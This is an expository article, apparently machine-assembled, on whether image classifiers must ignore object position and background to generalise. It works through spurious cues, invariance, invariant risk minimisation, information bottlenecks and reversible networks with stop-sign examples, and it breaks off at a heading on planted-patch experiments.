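# Whether image classifiers must ignore position and surroundings in order to generalise

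## The claim, and what "ignoring" content can mean

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image one of a fixed set of labels, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit sign". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are layered mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the labels people have given to a collection of example images. The classifier is useful only if it generalises, meaning that it also correctly labels images that were not used in training.

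The claim is that a classifier that generalises must give the same answer wherever the object is in the image and whatever surrounds it. People infer this from cases such as a stop sign photographed at a street corner. It is still a stop sign if the photographer turns the camera slightly and the sign lands in another part of the frame, or if the pedestrians around it leave.

Both halves of the claim appear in the research literature. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021), a long treatment of symmetry in neural networks, says it is common and reasonable to assume that an object's place in the image should not affect its classification, and concludes that the classifier must be insensitive to shifts. *Time for a Background Check!* (Sehwag, Oak and colleagues, 2020) proposes as a fundamental principle that a network should still predict correctly after the background is switched.

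The premise is hard to dispute, but the inference is less secure because it moves from a fact about stop signs to a rule for programs that receive only pixels. A crowd may be evidence about whether the label "stop sign" is true, for instance when the sign is small, blurred or half hidden, even though the crowd does not make the label true. Whether a classifier may use such evidence depends on the kind of generalisation its users want and on what they mean by "ignoring".

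### Training and testing

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual procedure, in which developers split their labelled images at random into a training set and a test set. They use the training set to choose a decision rule and the test set to measure how well that rule works on new images. Because the split is random, the two sets are statistically alike. If most stop signs in the training photographs stand among pedestrians, so do most of those in the test photographs. Accuracy on new images drawn in the same way as the training images is called same-distribution generalisation. According to Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, practitioners usually measure this when they assess how a classifier generalises.

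Generalisation under shift, by contrast, means accuracy on new images in which the relation between the label and the rest of the picture has changed. For example, the new images might show stop signs on empty rural roads and crowds at corners that have no sign.

A toy experiment by Geirhos and colleagues shows that a classifier can do well on new images and still fail when the objects move. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules could separate the two categories, based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) or location. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement. When location no longer matched category, its accuracy fell to chance, so it had learned the location rule.

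That rule was not a defect on the same-distribution test. It used position and still generalised, in the sense that standard test scores measure. Refusing to call this generalisation because the rule breaks so easily expresses a preference for generalisation under shift. It gives no reason to think that same-distribution generalisation requires ignoring position.

Requiring a classifier to generalise under shift is incomplete without specifying the shift. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) surveyed 287 papers and found that researchers rarely specify it. They point out that no classifier can cope with every possible change, since for any correlation one can describe a world in which it no longer holds. For example, the link between crowds and stop signs may break in a move from the city to the countryside but hold in a move from one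 city to another.

### Spurious cues and informative context

Incidental content is anything in an image that does not make the label true. Some of it is informative context, which helps to predict the label in the setting where people use the classifier. A spurious cue predicts the label in the training images but not reliably elsewhere. Experimenters sometimes create one by adding a small meaningless pattern, called a planted patch, to training images.

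The same content can be informative context in one setting and a spurious cue in another. Cows mostly stand on grass in photographs, and Geirhos and colleagues cite networks that fail on a cow at the beach. Grass is useful to a program that sorts pictures from pasture farms, but relying on it causes errors once the program has to handle pictures from beaches. *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (2019) proposes to narrow the possible labels for road signs by the vehicle's location, on the grounds that a highway has no stop signs and an intersection no speed limit signs. The location comes from a map rather than the picture, but the rule also relies on context, and it can fail where signs are placed differently.

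In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal, but only 12 of the 287 papers in Bell and Wang's survey framed it that way. The largest group, 126 papers, used the term for correlations that fail to generalise, and 104 used it for correlations that are irrelevant to the task. A correlation can be spurious in the statistical sense and still be useful for prediction. For example, tidal range and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, so one dependably predicts the other even though neither causes the other.

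*Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) adds a threshold for harm, counting a cue as harmful only if it triggers the label when the object is absent. A crowd would be harmful if it made the classifier output "stop sign" at a corner without one, but not if it only raised the score of a visible stop sign.

### Invariance and equivariance

Let *f* be the classifier, *x* an image and *T* a change to the image. The classifier is invariant to *T* if

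*f*(*T*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*)

for every image *x*. Here *T* may move the stop sign to another part of the frame, or replace the crowd with an empty pavement. Either way the sign itself stays as it was, whereas the stickers that Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put on a real stop sign alter the object, so attacks of that kind test something else.

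For position, mathematicians usually let *T* range over a group, a set of transformations that one can combine and undo, such as all shifts of an image. *Transversal Pooling Neural Networks* (2026) gives the definition in this form, requiring the equation to hold for every image and every member of the group. These shifts move the whole image, including both the sign and the crowd. Moving only the sign across a fixed background is a different operation, and a classifier may be invariant to one but not the other.

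The group definition fits surroundings badly, because no standard operation restores a crowd that an editor has erased. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) offers a definition that fits them better. Let *Z* stand for whatever should not matter, and let *X*(*z*) be the input that would have arisen had *Z* taken the value *z* with all else the same. The definition requires *f*(*X*(*z*)) = *f*(*X*(*z*′)) for any two values *z* and *z*′. The paper's examples are texts, but the definition also applies to images. This is hard to test, because no camera records the same moment both with and without the crowd. A tester has to produce the second picture by editing or restaging, and the edit may change more than intended.

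Whether a classifier ignores a cue also depends on which output is measured, because the label can stay the same while the numerical confidence changes. Reliance is how much a classifier's output changes when one cue is different and the rest of the image is the same. Invariance is zero reliance. Sehwag and colleagues define background invariance as accuracy that does not change when the background does. This is a coarser measure, because average accuracy can stay the same while some individual answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

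Invariance alone does not make a classifier useful, since a program that outputs "stop sign" for every image is perfectly invariant. *Geometric Deep Learning* gives a less trivial example. If a weighted sum of the pixels is invariant to all shifts, it can depend only on the image's average colour. A classifier that discards all spatial information at the outset cannot tell a stop sign from the same pixels arranged at random.

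Practical designs therefore begin with equivariance, in which the response moves along with the object:

*f*(*T*(*x*)) = *T*(*f*(*x*)).

The standard example is the convolutional layer, which applies the same small grid of weights, a filter, at every location and writes the results into a map. A filter that responds to the corner of an octagon responds wherever the corner is, so when the sign moves right, the peak in the map moves right by the same amount. Some tasks also need the final output to move with the sign, such as outlining it pixel by pixel. A classifier needs one more step, pooling, which takes the average or the maximum over the whole map and so discards the location of the peak.

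Many networks omit that step. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) point out that standard convolutional networks such as VGG-16 pass their maps to fully connected layers, which have separate weights for each location and so make the answer depend on absolute position again. Geirhos and colleagues, whose star-and-moon network was fully connected throughout, remark that a convolutional network could not have taken the location shortcut. This is true of convolutional networks that pool over the whole map at the end, but not of convolutional networks in general.

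### Three senses of "ignoring"

Someone who says that a classifier ignores the crowd in an image may mean that its output does not change when the crowd is removed, that its decision gives the crowd no weight, or that nobody could tell from the network's internal representation (the numbers its layers compute on the way to an answer) whether the crowd was there. These meanings are easy to confuse, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

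Position is the clearest case in which a program's output can be invariant without any loss of information. Suppose a program compares a template of a stop sign with the image at every location and keeps only the best match. *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (2026) demonstrates this mechanism with a generic shape. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average match was 0.270 with one fixed template and 0.717 with the best of 45 shifted and rescaled copies. As long as one of the copies falls on the sign, the best score hardly depends on where the sign is. But before the program picks the best score, it holds all 45, and the copy with the highest score shows where the sign is.

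The crowd shows how an unchanged output differs from zero weight. Let *s* be the strength of the network's evidence for a sign and *c* the strength of its evidence for a crowd, and suppose that it outputs "stop sign" when

*a*·*s* + *b*·*c*

exceeds a threshold. If *b* is zero, the crowd has no weight, though *c* remains available inside the network. If *b* is positive, the label may nevertheless be the same with and without the crowd in every clear photograph, because *a*·*s* passes the threshold unaided. Only a dim or partly hidden sign would show that the crowd can tip the decision. A tester who used nothing but clear photographs would find constant labels and miss the reliance. Nor does a zero for *b* settle the matter, since the network may compute *s* partly from the crowd.

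If removing the crowd from the image changes nothing in the network's internal representation, the answer cannot change either, because the network computes the answer from that representation. But the answer can stay the same even when the representation changes, and experiments on trained networks suggest that this happens routinely. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) took networks that had learned to use backgrounds and retrained only the final layer, on a small set of images in which background and object were no longer spuriously linked. The networks' decisions then depended mainly on the object. The earlier layers were unchanged, so the final layer still received the same information about the background but gave it less weight. *Complexity Matters* (2024) likewise found that networks keep spurious features in their representations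 even after they have learned the intended feature well.

An opposing view is that networks succeed by discarding information the task does not need. Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues (2023) call this an appealing hypothesis in *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training* and cite observations on image data in its favour. The retraining results are compatible with networks discarding some information, but they rule out the claim that a network must discard a cue before it can stop using it.

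"Cannot be recovered" also needs a qualification. If crowds tend to gather near stop signs, the output "stop sign" allows a better-than-chance guess that a crowd is present, even if the network ignores the crowd itself. The test is therefore whether the crowd can be recovered among images that share the same label. A theorem by Veitch and colleagues includes the same condition. When the label is a cause of the input, an invariant predictor's output is independent of the incidental factor conditional on the true label, but it need not be independent without that conditioning.

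### Relevance and the task

Whether the crowd is incidental depends on the question. It does not determine whether there is a stop sign, but it is highly relevant to whether the car may proceed, because a pedestrian may step into the road. Similarly, a sign's position does not affect whether it is present, but it can help determine which lane it governs. If a car's vision system answers several such questions from one shared internal representation, losing the information about the crowd would be dangerous. A network that kept this information but gave it no weight in the stop-sign decision could answer both questions.

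Bell and Wang illustrate this with a photograph from ImageNet, a large set of labelled images used as a standard test. It shows a person posing with a freshly caught fish, and its only label is "tench". The person counts as background only because the list of labels contains "tench" and "scuba diver" but neither "angler" nor "person". Whether a transformation matters also depends on the task. According to *Geometric Deep Learning*, a mirrored microscope image of tissue is equivalent to the original, since the sample could have lain either way up, but mirroring a road sign can change its meaning. People also ignore size only in some tasks. They recognise objects at almost any size, but *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI* (2020) notes that they attend to physical size when telling a real racing car from a model of one. Veitch and colleagues therefore leave each analyst to judge which dependencies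 are spurious for a particular use.

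## What theory says about when ignoring content is necessary

Using a crowd to recognise stop signs can help or hurt a classifier, depending on how reliably the crowd predicts the label. Suppose there are two equally common labels, "stop sign" and "other sign", and the classifier has two yes-or-no cues. The first is whether the visible sign looks like a stop sign, which agrees with the label in only 80% of images because many signs are distant or blurred. The second is whether there is a crowd, which agrees with the label in 90% of training images because 90% of stop signs have a crowd around them and 10% of other signs do. The two cues are independent given the label, so a blurred stop sign is as likely to have a crowd as a clear one.

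### The crowd in numbers

By Bayes' rule, each cue multiplies the odds of "stop sign". A sign that looks right multiplies them by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and a crowd multiplies them by 0.9/0.1 = 9. With both present, the odds are 36 to 1, a probability of 97%. If the sign looks right but there is no crowd, the odds are 4 to 9, or 31%. The crowd outweighs the sign whenever the two disagree, so the most accurate yes-or-no rule is to answer "stop sign" exactly when there is a crowd. This rule is right 90% of the time, compared with 80% for a rule that uses only the sign.

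New images drawn in the same way as the training images have the same 90% agreement, so the crowd rule scores 90% on them too. A classifier therefore does not need to ignore the crowd to generalise to images from the same distribution, and in this example ignoring it lowers accuracy by ten percentage points.

The result changes if the classifier is used in a place where crowds gather for other reasons. The crowd rule is then right as often as the presence of a crowd matches the label there, while the sign rule is still right 80% of the time.

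| Crowd agrees with label | Crowd rule | Sign rule | Best rule for that place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 80% | 90% (crowd means "stop sign") |
| 50% | 50% | 80% | 80% (sign only) |
| 10% | 10% | 80% | 90% (crowd means "other sign") |

The two rules are equally accurate at 80% agreement. If agreement falls from 90% to 85%, the relation has changed, but the crowd rule is still more accurate. Suppose users need one fixed rule for every rate of agreement between some minimum and 90%, and want its worst accuracy to be as high as possible. If the minimum is below 80%, the sign rule is the best choice, because no rule built from these two cues beats it at rates between 20% and 80%. So generalisation under shift requires ignoring the crowd only when the relation can change enough, and the threshold depends on how reliable the sign is.

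If the sign agrees with the label 95% of the time and the crowd again agrees 90% of the time, the sign multiplies the odds by 19 and outweighs the crowd whenever the two disagree. The best yes-or-no decision therefore ignores the crowd and is right 95% of the time, wherever the classifier is used. The crowd still affects the probability, which is 99.4% with a crowd and 67.9% without one when the sign looks right.

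This change in probability matters when someone acts on the probability rather than the label. A car might be set to brake whenever the probability of a stop sign exceeds 10%. When no stop sign is recognisable, the probability is 32% with a crowd and 0.6% without one, so the car brakes only if there is a crowd. Under distribution shift, the probabilities also become inaccurate, even though the labels stay as accurate as before. If the crowd's agreement with the true label falls to 10%, a sign that looks like a stop sign and has a crowd around it is a stop sign only 67.9% of the time, but the classifier still gives a probability of 99.4%.

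### Invariant risk minimisation

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation, pools all the images and minimises the average error. With the 80% and 90% cues, it would rely on the crowd. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) argue in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that pooling discards the evidence that would expose such a cue. They keep the training images sorted by "environment", meaning the place, time or conditions of collection. If 80% of cows stand on green pasture in one country's photographs and 90% in another's, the difference shows that the link between cows and grass is unstable.

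*Learning Explanations That Are Hard to Vary* (Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues, 2020) uses an analogy with two second-hand books of chess puzzles. One has red arrows showing the moves, and the other has handwritten solutions. A reader who learns to look for these marks can solve other puzzles in the same two books but none in a clean copy. Someone who had only the book with handwriting would not learn about the arrows, so comparing what each book teaches shows which lessons are about the marks and which are about chess.

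To turn this into a training objective, split the network into a representation Φ, which converts the image into features, and a classifier *w*, which converts the features into an answer. Let *R*ᵉ be the average error in environment *e*. Invariant risk minimisation is the problem

minimise over Φ and *w*: Σₑ *R*ᵉ(*w*∘Φ),

subject to: in every training environment *e*, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower error than *w*.

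For the usual error measures, the constraint means that the probability of the label given the features must be the same in every environment. Suppose the crowd agrees with the label 90% of the time in one city and 80% in another, while the sign agrees with it 80% of the time in both. If Φ retains the crowd, the best classifier multiplies the odds by 9 in the first city and by 4 in the second, so no single *w* is best in both. If Φ retains only the sign, the factor is 4 in both cities and the constraint holds. The constraint also holds if Φ retains nothing, but the first line of the problem excludes that solution because its error is too high.

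Solving one optimisation inside another is impractical for large networks. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace the constraint with a penalty:

minimise over Φ: Σₑ [ *R*ᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇*R*ᵉ(*w*·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken with respect to *w* at *w* = 1.

Here Φ produces the prediction and *w* is a single number fixed at 1. The gradient measures whether scaling all predictions up or down would lower the error in environment *e*. If it would, a different classifier would do better in that environment, and the penalty rises. The number λ sets the weight given to invariance relative to accuracy.

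Their main test closely resembles the crowd example. They labelled handwritten digits low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9), then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that a digit's shape agreed with its label 75% of the time. They coloured each digit red or green. Colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. Training with the penalty reached 70.8% and 66.9%. A network trained on grey digits reached 73.5% and 73.0%, and no rule that ignores colour can average more than 75%. The penalty therefore achieved most of the test accuracy possible without colour, but it lowered accuracy by more than 16 points in the training environments, where colour was a good predictor of the label.

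Arjovsky and colleagues also give a theoretical result that comes close to saying that generalising requires ignoring. They consider every environment that can be produced by altering the causal system behind the data, provided that the label's average value given its direct causes stays the same and its noise stays bounded. They state that a predictor has the lowest possible worst-case error across these environments if and only if it is invariant, and if and only if it uses only the label's direct causes. The result is this strong because the set of environments is so large. For example, one permitted change sets an incidental variable to a million whatever the label is, and a rule that gives such a variable any weight has no limit on its worst-case error. A crowd that is either present or absent, and that agrees with the label at least 85% of the time, is far from that case, and the arithmetic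 above favours using it.

Training can guarantee less. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance across the training environments extends to all environments if there are at least *d* − *r* + *d*/*r* of them, where *d* is the number of input dimensions and *r* the number of independent features that Φ retains. The training environments must also differ enough that none repeats the others. An image with thousands of pixels would require thousands of environments, although two were enough for the coloured digits. The paper has no corresponding theorem for non-linear networks.

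One argument for ordinary training is that people label photographs by looking at them, so if annotators agree, the relation between pixels and label is much the same in every environment. If the network can represent a rule that makes no errors in any environment, ordinary training on enough varied data can find it without an added penalty term.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* later showed that the practical version of invariant risk minimization can miss natural invariances, even in very simple problems modelled on the ones that motivated the method, and can then generalise worse than ordinary training. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, tested this and related methods on standard collections of real data and found no clear evidence that they do better than ordinary training.

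Qiao and Low do identify wrong labels as a condition that should favour such methods. A large network can fit every training image by memorising any that its main rule gets wrong. Under the sign rule it must memorise the mislabelled images, and under the crowd rule it must also deal with images where the crowd misleads. If the crowd agrees with the true label at rate γ and a share η of the labels is wrong, the network must memorise an extra share (1 − γ)(1 − 2η) of the images under the crowd rule. At γ = 90% this is 10% of the images when all labels are correct and 5% when a quarter are wrong, so label noise reduces the pressure to learn the sign. Invariant risk minimisation resisted this effect in experiments on synthetic data. The advantage did not carry over reliably to real data, where Qiao and Low conjecture that spurious cues do less damage than theory suggests.

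### When the object settles the label

In the coloured digits, colour adds information that shape lacks, because a quarter of the labels contradict the shape. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) argue in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that most datasets labelled by people are different, because the object alone determines the label and the background adds nothing. Invariant risk minimisation fails in this situation. If the sign always reveals the label, the probability of the label given both sign and crowd is the same in every city, so a representation that retains the crowd satisfies the method's constraint.

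Let *s* be 1 if the sign looks right and *c* be 1 if there is a crowd, and otherwise let each be 0. Consider classifiers that answer "stop sign" when

*a*·*s* + *b*·*c* > (*a* + *b*)/2.

With *a* = 3 and *b* = 2, a sign without a crowd scores 3, a crowd without a sign scores 2, and the threshold is 2.5. This classifier relies on the crowd but makes no errors, however often crowds and signs coincide. Every other classifier in which *a* exceeds the absolute value of *b* also makes no errors. Collecting images from more cities does not help to choose between these classifiers, because they all classify every image correctly in every city.

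They give different answers only when the crowd signal takes a value that training never contained. If an unusually dense crowd registers as *c* = 2, the classifier above scores 4 without any sign and gives the wrong answer. Ahuja and colleagues prove a general version for linear classifiers whose stable features separate the labels with a gap and stay within their training range. Some classifiers that rely on spurious features still reach the lowest possible error if new images contain only combinations of stable and spurious features that occurred in training, but none do if the spurious features can leave their training range. A classifier that uses the crowd is therefore at risk from a change in how often crowd and label agree when the sign is fallible, and from a crowd unlike any in training when the sign is decisive. Ahuja and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee success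 if the features of the object itself may leave the training range.

To select the classifier with *b* = 0, Ahuja and colleagues add an information bottleneck, a principle that favours the representation with the least information among those that predict the label well. Their combined problem is

minimise over *w* and Φ: Σₑ *h*ᵉ(*w*·Φ),

subject to: the average error is at most a set threshold, and *w* is the best classifier on top of Φ in every training environment.

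*h*ᵉ is the entropy of the output in environment *e*, which measures how varied the output is. In the two-cue example with 90% agreement, a representation that keeps only the sign has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that keeps both cues has 1.47 bits. Both allow perfect accuracy, so the bottleneck selects the lower-entropy one, which keeps only the sign. Keeping only the crowd also gives an entropy of 1 bit, but a tenth of the images are then misclassified, which fails the error condition.

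The bottleneck cannot replace the invariance constraint. In the original example, with the sign at 80% and the crowd at 90%, the crowd carries 0.53 bits of information about the label and the sign 0.28. A representation limited to one yes-or-no answer would therefore predict the label best by keeping the crowd. Ahuja and colleagues construct a similar case, in which a pair of stable features takes more information to represent than a simple spurious cue, and only the invariance constraint selects the stable pair.

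The guarantee requires strong assumptions. When the object fully determines the label, the model must be linear, and the object's features must be bounded, separate the labels with a gap and stay within the training range. The spurious features must also equal a linear function of the object's features plus bounded, zero-mean noise. When the object is only partly informative about the label, the theorem covers linear regression and requires more than 2*d* sufficiently varied environments.

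It also describes the exact solution, which training may not reach. In practice, the bottleneck penalises the variance of the output instead of its entropy. On one synthetic test with three environments, ordinary training had an error rate of 0.42, invariant risk minimisation 0.45, and the combined method 0.00. With six environments, the combined method's error rose to 0.43, while the bottleneck alone stayed at 0.02.

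### What removing a cue can cost

Khani and Liang (2020) show in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* that deleting an object's surroundings, such as the crowd around a sign, can lower accuracy even when the object fully determines the label. This can happen when there are too few training examples to establish how the label depends on the object's features.

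The analysis uses linear regression, where the answer is a number. The object has two features, *z*₁ and *z*₂, the correct answer is *y* = 2*z*₁ + 2*z*₂, and the spurious cue is *s* = *z*₁ + α*z*₂ for some number α. The only training example has *z*₁ = 1 and *z*₂ = 0, so *s* = 1 and *y* = 2. Many combinations of weights fit this example. The analysis assumes that training finds the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, as gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights, tends to do.

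Without the cue, the smallest solution puts weight 2 on *z*₁ and 0 on *z*₂, for a sum of squares of 4. With the cue, it puts weight 1 on *z*₁ and 1 on *s*, for a sum of 2. Because *s* contains α*z*₂, the second model in effect predicts 2*z*₁ + α*z*₂, even though *z*₂ never appeared in training. The correct coefficient of *z*₂ is 2, so the error is |α − 2| with the cue and 2 without it. Removing the cue therefore increases the error when α lies between 0 and 4, and reduces it when α is below 0 or above 4.

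The general result has the same form. Let θ and β list the coefficients of the answer and of the cue, let Π project onto the directions that the training examples cover, and let Σ describe how the features vary in the test data. The weight on the cue is

*w* = θᵀΠβ / (1 + βᵀΠβ).

The relation between cue and answer in the directions that training missed is *A* = βᵀ(*I* − Π)Σ(*I* − Π)θ, and *B* is the same expression with β in place of θ. Keeping the cue gives a lower error exactly when *w* and *A* have the same sign and |*w*| < 2|*A*|/*B*. In the small example, *w* is 1 and the condition reduces to 0 < α < 4.

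Whether removing a spurious cue reduces error depends on all the object's features, not just on how often the cue and the label occur together. A common remedy is to balance the training data so that the cue is equally frequent with every label. Khani and Liang construct cases where the cue and the label are independent in both training and test data, and removing the cue still raises the error. They also construct cases where the relation between cue and label is the same in training and test data, yet removing the cue lowers the error.

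They then trained classifiers on three tasks. In the first, the input was two handwritten digits side by side, the label was the left digit, and the cue was the right digit, which matched the left one 90% of the time. In the second, the task was to classify whether a celebrity in a photograph was wearing lipstick, with earrings as the cue. The third used online comments, some of them toxic, with words for social groups as the cue. There were only 1,000 labelled examples for each image task and 500 for the comments. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

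| Task | Cue included | Cue removed | Cue included, at its worst value | Cue removed, with self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit pairs | 92.7 | 92.1 | 47.3 | 92.7 |
| Lipstick | 83.5 | 82.5 | 66.7 | 83.2 |
| Toxic comments | 90.1 | 89.0 | 74.9 | 89.6 |

Removing the cue lowered average accuracy by about a point or less, but the effect varied between groups. Accuracy fell from 95.0% to 84.1% for people with both lipstick and earrings, and rose from 33.3% to 59.1% for people with earrings but no lipstick. In the third column of figures, an answer counts as correct only if it stays correct for every value of the cue, and the models that used the cue did far worse by that standard. Khani and Liang prove that this must be so in the linear setting. Their results support using the cue for average accuracy and removing it for protection against changes in the cue.

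In the image tasks, "removal" meant withholding a separate input that stated whether the person wore earrings, while the photograph still showed any earrings. The experiments therefore show the effect of losing an explicit label for incidental content, not of erasing the content itself. Accuracy can also fall when experimenters remove real surroundings. The loss in accuracy from withholding the label shrank as the number of training examples grew, as the theory predicts. In the lipstick task, removing a further cue, hair colour, also made the model somewhat more sensitive to earrings, so removing cues one at a time can shift reliance from one to another.

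The last column shows a way to avoid most of the loss. The model that uses the cue labels a large set of unlabelled examples, and a new model then learns to reproduce those labels without the cue. In the linear case, the new model's predictions match the original's exactly, because the unlabelled examples show how the cue depends on the object's features.

### Using an unstable cue in a new place

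When the crowd agrees with the label only 10% of the time in the table of crowd rules, it is as informative as it was in training, but with the opposite meaning. A classifier that reversed its use of the crowd cue there could reach 90% accuracy, while the sign rule stays at 80%. A fixed rule cannot make this switch, but *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood et al., 2023) shows how to learn what an unstable cue means in a new place without labels from there.

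Their method starts from a predictor that uses only stable features, such as one trained by invariant risk minimisation. In the crowd example, this predictor is the sign rule.

1. Collect unlabelled images from the new place and let the sign rule label them. About 80% of these provisional labels will be right.
2. Fit a separate predictor that guesses the provisional labels from the crowd alone. It must not see the sign, because the sign already reproduces its own labels perfectly and the crowd would then receive no weight.
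3. Correct for the errors in the provisional labels. If the crowd agrees with the true label at an unknown rate *q*, it agrees with the provisional label at rate 0.8*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*) = 0.2 + 0.6*q*. An observed agreement of 26% therefore means that *q* is 10%, and an observed 74% means that it is 90%.
4. Combine the corrected crowd predictor with the sign rule by multiplying their odds, as in the calculation with Bayes' rule.

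Where *q* is 10%, the combined classifier treats the absence of a crowd as strong evidence for a stop sign and is right 90% of the time. Where *q* is 50%, the crowd's factor is 1, so the classifier relies only on the sign. Eastwood and colleagues prove that, with enough unlabelled data, the procedure arrives at the best possible classifier for the new place as long as the stable predictor is better than chance. A much better predictor still helps. If the sign were right 51% of the time, observed agreement would vary only between 49% and 51% as *q* goes from 0 to 100%, so a tiny error in measuring agreement would cause a large error in the estimate of *q*.

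The proof assumes that the stable and unstable features are independent given the label within each environment. Crowds could easily violate this by standing in front of signs. The sign rule would then miss more stop signs when a crowd is present, and the correction in step 3 would misjudge how reliable the crowd is as a cue. The method also needs a batch of images from the new place in which the relationship between crowds and stop signs stays the same, so it cannot help with a single photograph from an unknown source. When these conditions hold, a classifier can use a changeable cue without assuming that it is as reliable as it was in training.

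### Position and the number of examples

It is hard to find out whether crowds will remain a reliable cue, but developers often know in advance that a shifted stop sign is still a stop sign. Arjovsky and colleagues distinguish their search for unknown invariances from the common practice of building known ones into the network or adding shifted copies of the training images. The main theoretical argument for building in invariance to position is that the network then needs fewer training examples.

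Suppose a sign can appear in 100 places and a classifier needs 20 examples to learn what it looks like. If the classifier has separate weights for each place, and nothing learned in one place helps in another, it needs 20 examples in each, or 2,000 images if the signs are evenly spread. If it uses the same weights everywhere, it needs only 20 images. The difference is larger when the signs are unevenly spread. If one sign in a thousand appears in a particular corner, it takes about 20,000 images to get 20 examples there. But if every sign is in the centre, both in training and in use, either classifier needs only 20 images.

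Formal results replace this count with a bound on the generalisation gap, the difference between the error on new images and the error on the training images. A typical bound has the form *K*/√*m*, where *m* is the number of training images and *K* measures how complicated the classifier is. Getting the bound below ε takes (*K*/ε)² images, so a tenfold reduction in *K* cuts the number of images needed by a factor of 100. *The role of invariance in spectral complexity-based generalization bounds* (Pitas, Loukas and colleagues, 2019) cites a result by Sokolić and colleagues that classifiers invariant to a set of discrete transformations can have a much smaller gap than others. If treating 100 shifted copies as one image lowers *K* tenfold, the bound gives the same reduction as the simple count. The reduction should be smaller if the shifted copies were already alike.

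For convolutional networks, Pitas and colleagues prove a bound under which the number of images needed grows with *q*²*d*²*b*, where *q* is the width of the filters, *d* the number of layers and *b* the number of filters per layer. An earlier bound grew with *n*²*d*²*b*, where *n* is the size of the image. The improvement comes from the small size of the filters and not from invariance, because Pitas and colleagues obtained practically the same bound for networks that have equally small filters but use separate weights at each position instead of reusing them. For the weights of trained networks, such bounds are also several orders of magnitude too loose to predict real error.

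Their experiment suggests that invariance does matter and that the bounds do not capture its effect. They trained a small convolutional network on 10,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set with ten categories, and tested it on another 10,000. In a second version, they replaced half of each set with shifted copies of the other half. At the same value of the complexity measure in the bound, the generalisation gap was smaller with the shifted copies, although the network was trained on only 5,000 distinct photographs. The comparison does not isolate invariance, since the test images were also less varied and the network was not fully invariant to position because it ended in a fully connected layer.

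This theory concerns how efficiently a classifier can learn. A network that isn't invariant to position can still generalise if its training images cover the places where objects will appear. In a task like the stars and moons of Geirhos and colleagues, where location also predicts the category in new images, invariance would remove a useful cue.

### Must a network discard what it does not need?

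A stronger claim about the inside of the network is that it can generalise only by throwing irrelevant information away. The usual argument for it rests on the information bottleneck. Let *X* be the image, *Y* the label and *T* the network's internal representation. The mutual information *I*(*X*;*T*) measures how much the representation reveals about the image, and *I*(*T*;*Y*) how much it reveals about the label. The principle is to make the first as small as possible while preserving the second, for instance by minimising

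*I*(*X*;*T*) − β·*I*(*T*;*Y*),

where β sets the value of information about the label.

The case for compression is that the more details a network retains, the more chances it has to fit a coincidence. Among a thousand photographs, some pattern of paving stones will match the labels by chance, but a network cannot use that pattern if its representation discards the paving stones. A representation that keeps only what bears on the label also cannot vary with the sign's position. Pitas and colleagues report that Achille and Soatto connected low information in a network's weights with representations that are invariant to irrelevant factors, but add that the work does not yield a meaningful bound on generalisation. The argument also gives no reason to expect compression to remove the crowd, which does bear on the label in the training images.

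The best-known counterexample is a network that discards nothing before its last step. Jacobsen and colleagues (2018), in *i-RevNet*, built it from layers that a program can run backwards. Each layer splits its input into two halves, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and computes

*y*₁ = *x*₂ and *y*₂ = *x*₁ + *F*(*x*₂),

where *F* is an ordinary piece of neural network. To undo the layer, take *x*₂ = *y*₁ and then *x*₁ = *y*₂ − *F*(*y*₁). The function *F* itself need not be reversible, because the program only has to compute it again and subtract. *Invertible Residual Networks* (2018), which proposes a related design, notes that this splitting gives exact formulas in both directions, whereas its own layers need a repeated approximation to run backwards.

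No matter how many of these layers the network has, its representation still determines the whole image, including the crowd and the position of every object. The network still classified new ImageNet photographs well. A network therefore does not need to lose information in its internal layers to generalise to new images from the same distribution, even on a large and varied collection of photographs.

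Defenders of the discarding hypothesis can correctly reply that the last step, which turns the representation into label scores, must lose information because a label contains far less information than a picture. They can also correctly reply that recoverable information may be present only in a form that the last step barely uses. But both replies concern what the decision uses, not what the internal layers retain. The bottleneck penalty of Ahuja and colleagues is also compatible with i-RevNet, because they apply it to the output, where i-RevNet loses information too. They use it to choose among classifiers that are equally accurate in training but differ under distribution shift.

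## Training experiments with planted patches

The calculations above show which rule is best when the reliability of each cue is known, but not which rule a network will learn. This is hard to find out from ordinary photographs, because nobody knows exactly how often crowds accompany stop signs or which pixels the crowd affects. Experimenters avoid both problems by adding a meaningless patch to some of the training images so that it predicts a label, then checking whether the network uses it.

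### The design

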